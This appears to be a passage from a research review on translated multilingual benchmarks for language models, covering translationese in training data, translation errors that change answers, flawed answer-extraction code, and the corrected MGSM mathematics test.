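| Task | Origin of the test | English training only (%) | With translations added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (entailment) | Translated from English | 80.1 | 84.3 |
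| PAWS-X (paraphrases) | Translated from English | 87.1 | 90.7 |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | Translated from English | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| XCOPA (causes and effects) | Translated from English | 69.1 | 67.6 |
| MARC (review ratings) | Original text | 60.6 | 60.8 |
| EXAMS (school exams) | Original text | 36.0 | 35.2 |

All three clear gains came on translated tests, and neither test of original text improved by more than 0.2 points. One would expect this if translated training data mainly helps with translated tests. But XCOPA is also a translation, and its score fell. Two original tests are also a very small sample. Unlike in the 2020 experiment, the translated copies multiplied the size of the training set, so some of the gains may come from more varied examples.

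### Instruction tuning on translated data

Developers now usually train a large language model further on instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning), rather than train a classifier for a single task. Most instruction data is in English, so they often translate it, and they often test the tuned model on translated benchmarks too. If the training and test data share the same flaws, those flaws may not show up in the scores. *Translated Benchmarks Can Be Misleading* (Kuulmets and Fishel, 2023) found that a translated test of Estonian question answering overestimated how well models did on original Estonian data.

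Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) directly compared native and translated training data in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*. They tuned eight base models in Spanish, Russian or Chinese. One version of the training data contained instructions and responses that native speakers wrote for the Aya project. The others were equally large samples of Aya's English data, translated by Google Translate or by Cohere's language model Command R.

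The models with native training data usually did better on tests originally written in Russian or Chinese. The team saw no clear difference on MGSM, the translated mathematics test, or on a machine-translated version of the MMLU exam. They concluded that translated multiple-choice and mathematics tests can miss a weakness that original tests reveal.

Their detailed results for Chinese are less consistent. The table shows the gain in points from training on native data, compared with the average of the two translated versions. CMMLU is an exam compiled from Chinese sources.

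| Base model | Lead of native data on CMMLU (original Chinese) | Lead of native data on MMLU (machine-translated into Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 2.2 | 3.4 |

Gemma and the smaller Qwen model show the expected pattern, but Llama and the larger Qwen model show the opposite. On average, native data leads by 2.5 points on the original exam and 2.0 on the translated one, a difference of only 0.5 points.

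Shared translationese explains the results even less well on tasks where the model writes its own answer, because translated questions in those tasks favoured native training data over translated data. On XQuAD, which is a translation, Llama 2 7B gave exactly the recorded answer 30.3% of the time with native training data and about 21% with translated data. When GPT-4-Turbo graded replies to open-ended questions, it gave much higher grades to models with native training data on translated questions, but not on original ones.

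Chen and colleagues also tested whether the problem with translated data is its language or its content. They translated the native Russian and Chinese instructions into English and back, which kept the content but added artifacts from two rounds of translation. All five models they compared still scored higher on CMMLU when trained on this data than on data translated once from English. With Google's translations, for example, Qwen1.5 7B scored 70.5% against 67.6%. Results on the Russian test were mixed. For the Chinese test, at least, having Chinese speakers choose the content seems to have mattered more than having text that read naturally. Content can also be improved without native writers. *The Art of Asking* (2025) reports that reworking translated prompts gave much better results than using them unchanged.

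### Recent results in Hebrew and Greek

In *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026) found a much larger contrast between translated and original tests. They built an entailment benchmark from existing Hebrew datasets for question answering, summarisation and paraphrase. For example, they turned a question and its answer into a statement that the passage entails. They tuned six language models on 15,000 pairs from HebNLI, a machine translation of MultiNLI into Hebrew. They scored the models with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of the three answers equal weight.

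Tuning raised scores on HebNLI's own translated test by 0.203 on average. On the tests made from Hebrew text, the three weakest models gained between 0.01 and 0.19, while the three strongest lost between 0.26 and 0.29. A developer with only the translated test would have seen a large improvement in the three strongest models and missed these losses.

But translation may explain only a small part of this loss. The three strongest models mislabeled 2% to 3% of the neutral pairs as contradictions before tuning and 59% to 75% afterwards. In the new benchmark, a neutral pair combines a premise with a similar sentence from a different document, whereas people wrote MultiNLI's neutral hypotheses to go with their premises. The models may just have learned MultiNLI's boundary between "neutral" and "contradiction", since their accuracy at telling entailments from contradictions fell by only 0.02 to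 0.11. Tuning on another translated Hebrew dataset, LCHAIM, also lowered the average HebNLI score by 0.034, so being translated from English isn't enough to make two datasets alike.

A Greek experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of translation, because all its test questions come from the same English source. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, tuned open models to reason in Greek and tested them on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. People had translated 250 of the problems into Greek, and a commercial language model had translated another 1,095. That commercial model had also written the mathematical reasoning in the training data.

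On the human-translated problems, the untuned model scored 95.6% and a version tuned only on reasoning examples scored 93.6%. That gap is only five problems out of 250, so the tuned model may not be worse. On the machine-translated problems, the untuned model scored 90.7% and the tuned one 95.3%, a lead of about 50 problems. If the machine-translated problems had just been harder, both scores should have fallen, but the tuned model's score rose. Kirouane and Petrocheilos think the tuned models had adapted to the translator's style of Greek. An ordinary contamination check wouldn't detect such adaptation, because it looks for test questions in the training data, and these questions were new to the model.

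### Translated text in pretraining

Translated text is also common in pretraining, the stage where a model first learns language. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) presents a collection of more than a trillion tokens, or pieces of words, translated across 36 languages. In Norwegian, models trained on original text did better throughout training than those trained on translations at completing idioms and answering the public broadcaster's quiz questions. The paper still recommends using translated data alongside original text, since it seems to add useful general knowledge. But it warns that translated benchmarks partly measure how well a model has absorbed the source language's perspective, which gives models trained on translations an advantage.

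To study the effect of translated wording, Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small English models on equal amounts of original English and of English machine-translated from 24 languages. She measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On original English web text, the model trained on a gigabyte of original English reached 15.25, and the best model trained on translations, from Swedish, reached 20.96. The original training text came from the same web collection as the test, which exaggerates the difference. On a grammar test, the same two models were only about one point apart, at 75.4% and 74.4%.

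Having a language model write training examples directly in the target language doesn't avoid the problem. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found translationese in model-written text in every language it examined, and more of it in languages other than English. Model-written Swahili training data may therefore resemble a translated benchmark more than it resembles what Swahili speakers write, even if it was never translated.

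## How often do translation errors change the right answer, and in which languages?

There is no good count of how many translated questions no longer match their recorded answers. The closest is a sample of the entailment test XNLI that native speakers relabelled, and their labels suggest the problem is serious in Hindi and Urdu. Larger studies count translation errors of every kind, including harmless ones, and estimate how much they lower scores. The loss seems to be between one and five points in European languages.

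### How an error breaks a question

In part of the MMLU exam, models must judge whether an action is morally wrong. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, describe a French version that translates "Wrong" as "Faux", which means "false" or "incorrect". This turns a moral question into a factual one, and a model that answered the English version correctly got the French version wrong. In a Slovenian question of the same kind, the options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" were translated identically. If one of them is the recorded answer, even a model that can work out the correct answer can only choose between the two at random.

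Mistranslated names can also cause errors. Plaza, Melero and colleagues (2024), in *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks*, found an MMLU question whose correct answer is the landscape painter John Constable. Microsoft's Azure Translator changed his name to "Juan Alguacil" ("alguacil" is a Spanish word for a constable) but left the other three painters' names unchanged. GPT-4 chose Joshua Reynolds, but it answered correctly when given a translation that kept Constable's name.

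Human translators make such mistakes too. Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024), in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, found an XNLI pair labelled as a contradiction, in which the English premise describes "a pretty scary day" and the hypothesis says the day was relaxing. The Urdu translator rendered "pretty scary" as "khoobsoorat" (beautiful). A beautiful day can easily be relaxing, so the model's answer of "neutral" was reasonable for the Urdu pair, but it counted as wrong.

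Many translation errors don't change the right answer. A Romanian version of a school mathematics problem changes pounds of nuts to kilograms throughout. Thellmann and colleagues list this among the errors that invalidate a calculation, but if the prices and quantities keep their numbers, the answer stays the same. A Danish problem in which 2 miles became 3 kilometres is more likely to have a different answer, because the number changed along with the unit. The number of questions with errors can therefore be much higher than the number whose answer changed.

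### Asking native speakers to relabel XNLI

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether the English labels still fit XNLI's translated pairs by having native speakers label 200 random pairs each in English, Hindi and Urdu from scratch. Two annotators labelled each pair, and a third settled disagreements. The team did the same with 200 pairs per language that Google Translate had translated into Hindi and Urdu.

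| Version of the pairs | English | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English, or XNLI's human translation: recorded label recovered (%) | 90.5 | 66.5 | 60 |
| Google's translation: recorded label recovered (%) | – | 80 | 71 |

Conneau and colleagues ran a similar check when they built XNLI, but only on English and French. Their annotators recovered 85% of the English labels and 83% of the French ones, and the researchers concluded that translation had lost nothing. That conclusion was fair for French but did not hold for Hindi and Urdu.

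Annotators disagreed with 9.5% of the labels even in English, where translation played no part, so their disagreement with 40% of the Urdu labels does not mean that all of those labels are wrong. They also agreed less with each other in Hindi and Urdu. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, was 0.64 in English, 0.43 in Hindi and 0.37 in Urdu. Most disagreements were about whether a pair was neutral. Strict annotators called a pair neutral if the hypothesis added any detail, while more relaxed ones accepted it as an entailment. Some labels may have been lost because the Hindi and Urdu annotators were stricter, or because clumsy text left more room for interpretation.

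The 40% figure also looks too high given the scores of XLM-R, the multilingual model in these experiments. XLM-R matched the recorded label on about 75% of the Urdu test. If 40% of the labels had become wrong, a model that read the Urdu correctly should have matched only about 60%. XLM-R may have relied partly on surface cues that remained after translation, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

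Comparing the two translations within one language avoids part of this problem, since a strict annotator should be about equally strict with both. Speakers recovered the labels 13.5 points more often from Google's Hindi than from the human translators' Hindi, and 11 points more often in Urdu. Each sample had 200 pairs, so these differences are uncertain by about 9 points either way. Still, they suggest that in about a tenth of pairs, XNLI's human translators changed an answer that Google would have kept. Google probably changed the answer in some pairs too, so the total share of changed answers should be higher.

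### Did the Swahili gap shrink to 3.8 points?

Agrawal and colleagues also used XLM-R, trained for the task on back-translated English, to estimate how much poor translation had widened the accuracy gap. They tested it on the human translations, on Google's translations of the English pairs, and on English text that Google had translated into each language and back. For each version, the table shows how many points lower the model scored than on the original English.

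| Version of the test | Language the model reads | French | Hindi | Urdu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | Language of the column | 4.7 | 9.6 | 13.6 | 14.5 |
| Google's translation | Language of the column | 2.6 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 10.3 |
| Google's translation, there and back | English | 1.2 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

Between the first row and the last, the Swahili gap falls from 14.5 points to 3.8 and the Urdu gap from 13.6 to 3.1. From this comparison, the paper concludes that earlier work had greatly overestimated the gap in low-resource languages.

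But the text behind the last row is in English. A model that couldn't read Swahili could still have a gap of 3.8 points there, as long as Google could translate Swahili. The figure reflects how much of the English survives Google's round trip and how well XLM-R handles the result, not XLM-R's ability in Swahili.

The middle row is a better guide because the model has to read the language. Replacing the human translation with Google's cut the gap by 7.3 points in Urdu, which is more than half. In Swahili it cut the gap by 4.2 points, less than a third, leaving a gap of 10.3 points.

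Even these reductions may not come entirely from fewer errors. The French gap also fell by 2.1 points, although the earlier relabelling had found almost no damage in French. Machine translation is usually more literal than human translation, so it may preserve more of the shared words that models use as a cue. If this effect reduces the gap by about 2 points in every language, poor human translation accounts for about 2 points of the gap in Swahili and 5 in Urdu.

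The last row makes it less likely that the remaining 10.3 points are also mostly a translation problem, though Google's Swahili surely has errors too. For that row, Google translated its Swahili back into English, and XLM-R scored 85.4% on the result, compared with 78.9% on the Swahili itself. The Swahili must therefore have kept most of the information needed to answer, and a good part of the 6.5-point difference is probably XLM-R's own weakness in Swahili. The comparison isn't clean, because a translation system can sometimes undo its own mistakes on the way back and this model's training favoured back-translated English.

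Results on two other tests suggest that the quality of a particular translation job matters as well as the language. On the paraphrase test PAWS-X, XLM-R scored higher on machine translations than on human ones by 4.9 points in Korean and 4.4 in Chinese, which is not a low-resource language, but by only 1.4 in German. In French, it scored slightly lower on the machine translations. On the question-answering test MLQA, Agrawal and colleagues found no sign that Hindi translators had done worse than a machine. They suggest that XNLI is more fragile because its translators didn't know the recorded label, so they couldn't notice when they had changed the relation between the two sentences.

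### How many points does an error cost?

Thellmann and colleagues studied a broader set of tests and many more answers, from newer models. They used EU20, a set of five English benchmarks that DeepL translated into 20 European languages. The main analysis covers three of the five: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ARC (school science questions). It includes 651 translated questions, counting each language version separately, and 4,993 answers from eight models.

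Four language models, including GPT-5.2, marked errors of meaning, grammar and style in the translations, following a simplified version of the MQM scheme. GPT-5.2 also looked for flaws in the English originals, such as contradictions or typos. One English question said "terrestrial plants" where it meant "planets", and the German version accurately translated "plants", so the mistake should not count against the translation.

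The team then used a logistic regression to estimate how an error changes the chance of a correct answer:

probability of a correct answer = σ(*β*₁*T* + *β*₂*S* + *β*₃*E* + *C*)

Here *T* is 1 if the translation has at least one marked error and 0 if it has none. *S* is the same indicator for flaws in the English original. *E* is 1 if the same model answered the English version correctly. *C* adjusts for the language, the benchmark and the model, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The regression controls for *E* because long, complicated questions are harder both to translate and to answer. Without this control, the estimated effect of translation errors would include failures on questions that the model couldn't solve in any language.

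A translation error lowered the probability of a correct answer by 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on which language model had marked the errors. Among questions that a model had answered correctly in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. When the errors were marked by xCOMET, an error-marking tool related to the COMET quality measure, the drop was 4.6 points, with a confidence interval that just reached zero. Flaws in the English originals had a smaller effect of about 3.5 points, which was not reliably distinguishable from zero.

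GPT-5.2 labeled 63% of the translated observations as involving at least one error, and errors lowered scores on the affected questions by 6.76 points. Multiplying the two gives an overall loss of about 4.3 points.

This figure may be too high. The team also used the fitted regression to predict what each model would have scored if the translations had contained no errors. With GPT-5.2's labels, the predicted gain was only about 2 to 2.5 points, and the confidence intervals included zero. The predicted gain was 1.1 to 1.4 points with Llama 4's labels and 3.6 to 4.6 points with Mistral Large's. It is unclear why the two calculations based on GPT-5.2's labels differ so much.

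The labels themselves are also shaky. Professional linguists annotated 225 translated items by hand, 25 in each of nine languages, and GPT-5.2 came closest to marking the same passages. Its agreement with them was 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other systems managed 0.28 or less. The five automatic annotators hardly agreed with each other on which items had an error at all. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement on which 0 means chance level, was 0.037. (It also tends to run low when nearly every item has an error, which may be true here.)

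A single awkward phrase makes *T* equal 1, so the 63% is not the share of questions whose right answer changed. An average drop of 7 points would be consistent with most errors having no effect and a few ruining the question.

The design is also correlational. The regression compares questions with translation errors to questions without them, and controlling for the English answer can't remove every other difference between the two groups. A legal question full of technical terms may be easy for a model in English, hard for DeepL to translate, and hard for the model in Latvian even when translated perfectly. The regression would count all of that difficulty as the effect of an error. Annotators who barely agreed on where the errors were still produced similar estimates, which is a little suspicious, since they may all have been picking out difficult text. However, random mistakes in the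 labels usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

#### Why the rankings barely changed

Removing the estimated effect of errors barely changed the ranking of the eight models, with a rank correlation above 0.999. Thellmann and colleagues take this as a sign that errors lower every model's score by about the same amount.

But the method nearly guarantees this result. The regression uses a single coefficient for translation errors across all eight models, so it can't detect whether errors lower one model's score more than another's. By the earlier arithmetic, a ruined question should lower stronger models' scores more. To test this, the team would have needed to estimate a separate effect for each model.

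### Correcting the questions and asking again

A more direct way to measure the effect of translation errors is to correct them and run the model again. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found translation errors in the mathematics test MGSM (see the next section). Plaza and colleagues had already tried correcting part of the Spanish MMLU. They tested GPT-4 on 1,194 questions on philosophy, US foreign policy and miscellaneous topics, in English and in Spanish translations by Azure and by ChatGPT. OpenAI had used Azure's translations to test GPT-4 in other languages.

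GPT-4 missed 93 questions in English and 141 in Azure's Spanish translation, a gap of 4.0 points. It got 69 questions right in English but wrong in the translation. Two experts checked these 69 and found translation errors in 59. After they corrected the errors, GPT-4 answered 34 of the 69 correctly. Those 34 questions amount to 2.8 points, about 70% of the gap.

ChatGPT's translations were better. GPT-4 missed 57 questions in ChatGPT's translation that it had answered correctly in English. The experts found faults in only 25 of them, and once these were corrected, GPT-4 answered about a quarter of the 57 correctly. The difference between the two translations was largest in philosophy, where the experts found faults in 25 of the 29 questions GPT-4 missed in Azure's translation but only 4 of the 21 it missed in ChatGPT's.

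These results probably overstate the damage, because the team rechecked only questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly in English and incorrectly in Spanish. GPT-4 doesn't always give the same answer twice, so it would have answered some of these correctly on a second attempt without any correction. The check also left out questions that GPT-4 got right in Spanish by luck, and correcting those could turn some of them into failures. The study is still useful for estimating how often an error matters. GPT-4 still got 25 of the 59 faulty questions wrong after correction, so the fault probably wasn't the only reason it had missed them.

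Some questions can't be corrected. One asks what people meant by the "American multiplication table", an expression for the rapid growth of the US population. Spanish has no equivalent. Both systems translated the expression word for word, and GPT-4 got the question wrong both times.

### Which languages have more errors?

Native speakers have also checked machine translations in languages other than Hindi and Urdu, though usually without measuring the effect on scores. In *Evaluating the Elementary Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models with MultiQ* (2024), speakers of 19 languages judged translations of 200 simple questions and accepted 91.6% on average. They accepted 99% in Italian and German, 82.2% in Arabic and 60% in Tagalog. The rates would probably be lower for longer exam questions.

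*Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) used three language models to search all of EU20 for errors, and counted an error when at least two models found the same type in an item. Error-free items were generally more common in Germanic and Romance languages, such as Danish and French, than in Baltic and Balkan ones, but their share depended more on the test than on the language.

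| Test | Items with a change of meaning, per 1,000 (range over languages) | Items with no error, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 90–250 | 72.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 150–322 | 66.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 146–303 | 65.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 170–347 | 56.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | up to 744 | 19.3 |

HellaSwag has long passages, and its answer options are often sentence fragments, which DeepL handled badly. In 327 of the 10,042 questions, at least one language version was missing the entire text of an answer option. Latvian had the highest mistranslation rate, at 744 per 1,000. ARC's questions are short and complete, and they had far fewer errors than HellaSwag's in every language.

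The differences the audit found between languages call for some caution, because the audit is fully automatic and such a system may be worse at judging some languages than others. In *IndicDBBench* (2026), a test in which models turn questions in Indian languages into database queries, an automatic quality measure from the COMET family flagged 26% of the Marathi translations as suspect but only 1.5% of the Bengali ones. Yet models did no worse on the flagged Marathi questions than on comparable ones, and leaving the flagged questions out hardly changed the gap with English. The measure seems to give Marathi low scores whether or not the translation is bad.

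Human reviewers found that Icelandic tests differ greatly in quality. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026), three specialists in Icelandic and language technology labeled items sampled from 12 tests as valid, flawed or severely flawed. None of the 250 items from the machine-translated HellaSwag was valid. Fewer than 10% were valid in the machine-translated MMLU, though that sample had only 28 items. The reviewers found no severely flawed items in their sample from WinoGrande, a commonsense test that people had translated and adapted to Iceland.

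The translation system alone doesn't explain the results. Two Icelandic versions of ARC both came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the reviewers judged 55% of the items valid in one and 20% in the other. One item in the weaker version consisted of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times.

Tests labeled as human-translated can also contain translation errors. The reading test Belebele officially involved no machine translation, yet relatively few of its sampled Icelandic items were valid. In one, the correct answer is the country Turkey, but the Icelandic option is "kalkúnn", the bird. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that some translators used machine translation anyway. They didn't measure how these faults affect scores. A model may still work out what a badly worded question means, as they point out, but it would have a harder time when the correct answer itself is mistranslated.

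### A gap between equally able languages

Suppose a model is equally able in two languages, and translation errors lower its accuracy by an average of 7 points on the questions that contain them, roughly what Thellmann and colleagues estimated. If 20% of the questions in the first language have errors, its score there falls by 0.20 × 7 = 1.4 points. If 60% of the questions in the second have errors, its score falls by 0.60 × 7 = 4.2 points. The model then scores 2.8 points lower in the second language, entirely because of translation errors.

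The EU20 audit suggests a smaller difference for MMLU. Mistranslation rates ranged from 15% in the best language to about 32% in the worst. At 7 points per mistranslated question, the scores in those two languages would differ by about 1.2 points. This estimate is rough because the audit and the regression counted errors differently, but it is still larger than the gap of roughly 0.7 points estimated earlier for Claude Fable 5.2 in Swahili.

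The seven-point estimate may also be wrong for current models. The eight models in the regression answered only 59% of the translated questions correctly. A stronger model can lose more accuracy when an error makes the recorded answer wrong, but it may also be better at guessing what a clumsy sentence was supposed to mean. Which effect is larger probably depends on the error.

### Tests that nobody translated have faults too

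Translation is not the only source of faulty questions in non-English tests. In *Test Set Quality in Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Kranti, Bernier-Colborne and colleagues (2025) checked the French and Telugu parts of INCLUDE, a collection of local exam questions. Native speakers found questions that referred to missing figures, had several valid answers, or asked about a "recent" event without giving the year. The team removed the faulty questions instead of correcting them, which left 327 of 419 in French and 286 of 548 in Telugu, where a common problem was that the text was in English. They were also stricter in Telugu, where one annotator's objection was enough to remove a question.

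All ten models tested scored higher on the cleaned sets, by up to 9.2% in French and 9.5% in Telugu. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest gain in Telugu, while five others gained either less than 1% or slightly more than 3%. The smaller models had often scored little better than guessing in Telugu, so they had few correct answers to lose to faulty questions.

*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) also found faults in an Indian-language test built from questions collected online. It reports that cleaning the questions changed accuracy in proportion to how many faults each language had, much as the calculation above assumes.

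Removing faulty questions from a test can widen or narrow the gap between languages. GPT-4o gained 9.2% in French and only 3.2% in Telugu, so its French score moved further ahead of its Telugu score. Llama 3.3 70B gained more in Telugu than in French, which narrowed its gap.

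## What happened when a multilingual mathematics test was corrected?

In November 2025, a team at Google published a corrected version of the mathematics test MGSM. On the original version, all eleven models the team tested scored lower in every other language than in English. On the corrected version, the gap almost disappeared for the strongest models, but several weaker ones still did much worse in languages such as Swahili and Telugu.

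MGSM seemed unlikely to have serious faults, because professionals had translated its 250 math word problems into ten other languages and every answer is a number.

### Lower scores in French than in Swahili

Peter and colleagues started with the original questions and evaluation code from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions and benchmarks. The code supplies a prompt in each language and a short program that finds the number in the model's reply. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English, 95.2% in Swahili and 80.0% in French. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.6%, 94.4% and 82.4% in the same languages. Eight of the eleven models did worse in French than in Swahili.

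A lack of ability in French is a poor explanation for this gap. Developers have far more French text than Swahili text to train on, so the gap should be larger in Swahili. The strongest models from three different companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also all scored lowest in French. The team therefore began to suspect the test, and looked at questions that models answered correctly in some languages but missed in others.

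### Questions that had changed their meaning

Some of the translations were wrong. In one English problem, a glass costs $5, but "every second glass" costs 60% of the price. The German version uses "jedes weitere Glas", which means each additional glass. Ten glasses would cost $40 under the English rule and $32 under the German one, so a model that solved the German problem correctly would be marked wrong. Another German question is about how many girls are in the scouts, while the English original is about how many are not. In a third problem, "5 less" became "5 times less".

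A wrong translation didn't always lead to a wrong answer. One German problem has "Thursday" where the English has "Tuesday", which makes the question unanswerable if read strictly. Most models inferred the intended meaning, and the team noticed the mistake only by reading the question.

The English originals had faults too. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) used the corrected test in *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* and counted 22 English questions that differ from the original. One had misstated the relation between two salaries, so a correct calculation gave about $99,077 instead of the recorded answer of $95,200. Most of the faulty questions that Peter and colleagues describe were ambiguous. In one, a man of 34 has taken four vacations a year since he was 23 and has one quilt block for each vacation. He has 44 or 48 blocks, depending on whether both the first and the last year count.

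Errors in the original English questions lower scores in every language, so they don't necessarily create a gap between languages. But they can contribute to one, because when a phrase has two readings, a translator who has to choose between them may pick the one that doesn't fit the recorded answer.

### A program that misread numbers

The other main cause was the way Kaggle's program extracted answers, not the translation. The program looked for the word "Answer" in the language of the question, deleted any commas after it and took the last number, treating a full stop as a decimal point. This works in English, where people write two thousand as 2,000. A model replying in French may write 2.000, which the program reads as 2. If the model writes 2 000, with a space, the program finds two numbers and keeps only the zeros.

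Bengali has its own numerals, and the program counted replies that used them as wrong. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored 45.2% in Bengali. When the team replaced the program with one that could convert Bengali numerals, the model's score rose to 86.4%, the same as its score in Swahili.

The new program takes the last number anywhere in the reply. It drops two zeros after a comma or full stop, treating them as cents, and then removes all remaining separators, so it would read 3,5 as 35. This does little harm on MGSM, where the prompt asks for a whole number, but Peter and colleagues warn others to revise the program before using it on new tasks. The program also no longer requires the word "Answer", so a reply can be marked correct even if it doesn't follow the requested format. The team attributes GPT-5's improvement in French to number formatting, but some of it may come from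 dropping the "Answer" requirement.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a similar mistake in their own program, which misread Greek numbers. Greek uses the full stop and comma the same way as the French examples above. One model wrote six answers with a Greek thousands separator, and the program marked five of them wrong although they were right. This lowered the model's score by only 0.45 points. But they found the fault while checking whether to reuse the program as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce whatever scores well. Used that way, the program would have taught the model to avoid writing numbers the Greek way.

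Wording can cause the same problem. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) describes a comparison of English and Bengali in which the scoring program accepted only one fixed answer format. The reply "the correct answer is (b)" got no credit, and such failures affected the two languages unequally.

### How much each correction contributed

Peter and colleagues scored every model with the old and new questions and with the old and new programs, so readers can separate the effect of the new questions from that of the new programs.

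| Model and language | Original test (%) | New program only (%) | Corrected questions only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 97.6 | 97.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5, Swahili | 95.2 | 95.2 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Bengali | 90.4 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 98.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 81.2 |

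GPT-5 originally scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English, a gap of 44 questions. The new program raised the French score by 10 points, or 25 questions, and left the English score unchanged. Correcting the questions then added 8.4 points in French and 2.0 in English, which reduced the gap to 1.2 points, or three questions. The order of the two steps made little difference, since correcting the questions first adds 8.0 points in French and the program then adds 10.4.

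French is an extreme case, though. Averaged over all ten languages, GPT-5's gap was 5.4 points on the original test, 3.9 with the new program, and 0.4 with both the new program and the corrected questions. Most of the average gap therefore came from the questions. In six of the ten languages, the new program made no difference to GPT-5's score.

In Bengali, the two corrections depended on each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.2 points from correcting only the questions or only the program, but 8.4 from correcting both. Gemma 3 27B lost a little when only the questions changed. Perhaps the new Bengali questions led models to answer in Bengali numerals more often, which the old program couldn't handle. A laboratory that adopts the corrected questions but keeps the old program would still find a Bengali gap. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would be 8.0 points, slightly more than on the original test.

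### Rewriting questions until models could solve them

Peter and colleagues gave the questions to several models and picked out those that most of the strong models failed, rather than checking all the translations by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated these questions again, and the team used Gemini to check that the new versions kept all the relevant facts. If the models still failed on the new versions, the team repeated the process, or reworded the English original if it seemed ambiguous.

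This procedure favours high scores. A model may fail a question because the translation is wrong or because the model is weak in that language, and in both cases the procedure rewords the question until the models solve it. Suppose the strong models could solve only 95% of sound Swahili questions, and mostly failed the same ones. They would miss about 12 of the 250. Rewriting those 12 in simpler Swahili until the models solved them would bring the scores close to 100%, even though the models understood Swahili no better. A translation error that made a question easier would also stay in the test, because nobody would have a reason to look at it.

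Ki and colleagues counted 45 changed French questions, on which GPT-5 got 21 more answers right after the correction. That is a gain of 47 percentage points, while Thellmann and colleagues estimated that an average translation error lowers accuracy by about 7. The gain is this large because the method picked questions that models were already failing, so it is weak evidence of how much harm an ordinary translation error does.

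Even so, selection probably doesn't explain most of the French improvement. The strongest models know French well, so a weakness in French is unlikely to be why GPT-5 failed 21 school problems. The German examples are also plain mistakes that would mislead a human reader. The cause is less certain for Swahili and Telugu, where the models are more likely to have real weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified most of the changes as making a question clearer, and corrections of wrong values or facts were the next most common type. Some of the clearer versions may have replaced translations that were correct but difficult. If the team had also retranslated a random sample of questions, whether or not models had failed them, the results would have shown how much the new wording helped by itself.

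Standard measures of translation quality also don't distinguish a repaired mistake from a smoother sentence. Ki and colleagues found that COMET scores rose by at most 0.002 in any language. GPT-4o's ratings of the translations, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 98.8 to 99.4 in French and from 97.2 to 97.8 in Swahili. By these measures, the corrected translations look slightly better on average.

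### Too easy for the strongest models

After both corrections, the gap between a model's best and worst language was 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.6 for GPT-5 and 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. English wasn't the best language for any of them. But a test this easy has a ceiling effect, because a model may understand Swahili noticeably less well than English and still solve nearly everything in both. GPT-5 missed one question in English and four in Swahili, which is too few to compare given the sampling error in such a small test. In a revised version of their paper, Peter and colleagues acknowledge that harder tests might still show significant gaps.

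MGSM is still hard enough to show gaps in weaker models.

| Model and language | Gap with English, original test (points) | Gap after both corrections (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 22.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Swahili | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Swahili | 12.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano, Telugu | 17.6 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V3, Telugu | 12.4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Swahili | 6.4 | 2.8 |

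GPT OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili after the corrections. Faulty questions can't explain this gap, because GPT-5 answered 98.4% of the same Swahili questions correctly. For Gemma 3 12B, the corrections raised the English score almost as much as the Swahili score, so the gap between them barely changed.

### Newer models and other mathematics tests

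In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the original, uncorrected questions and did not cite the correction. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 98.0% in English, 97.6% in Swahili and 90.7% in French. The researchers prompted the models to reason in English, which probably kept French number formats out of the replies. GPT-5 scored 89.9% in French, almost exactly what Peter and colleagues had found after fixing only the program. The uncorrected questions therefore probably account for much of the remaining French gap in these results.

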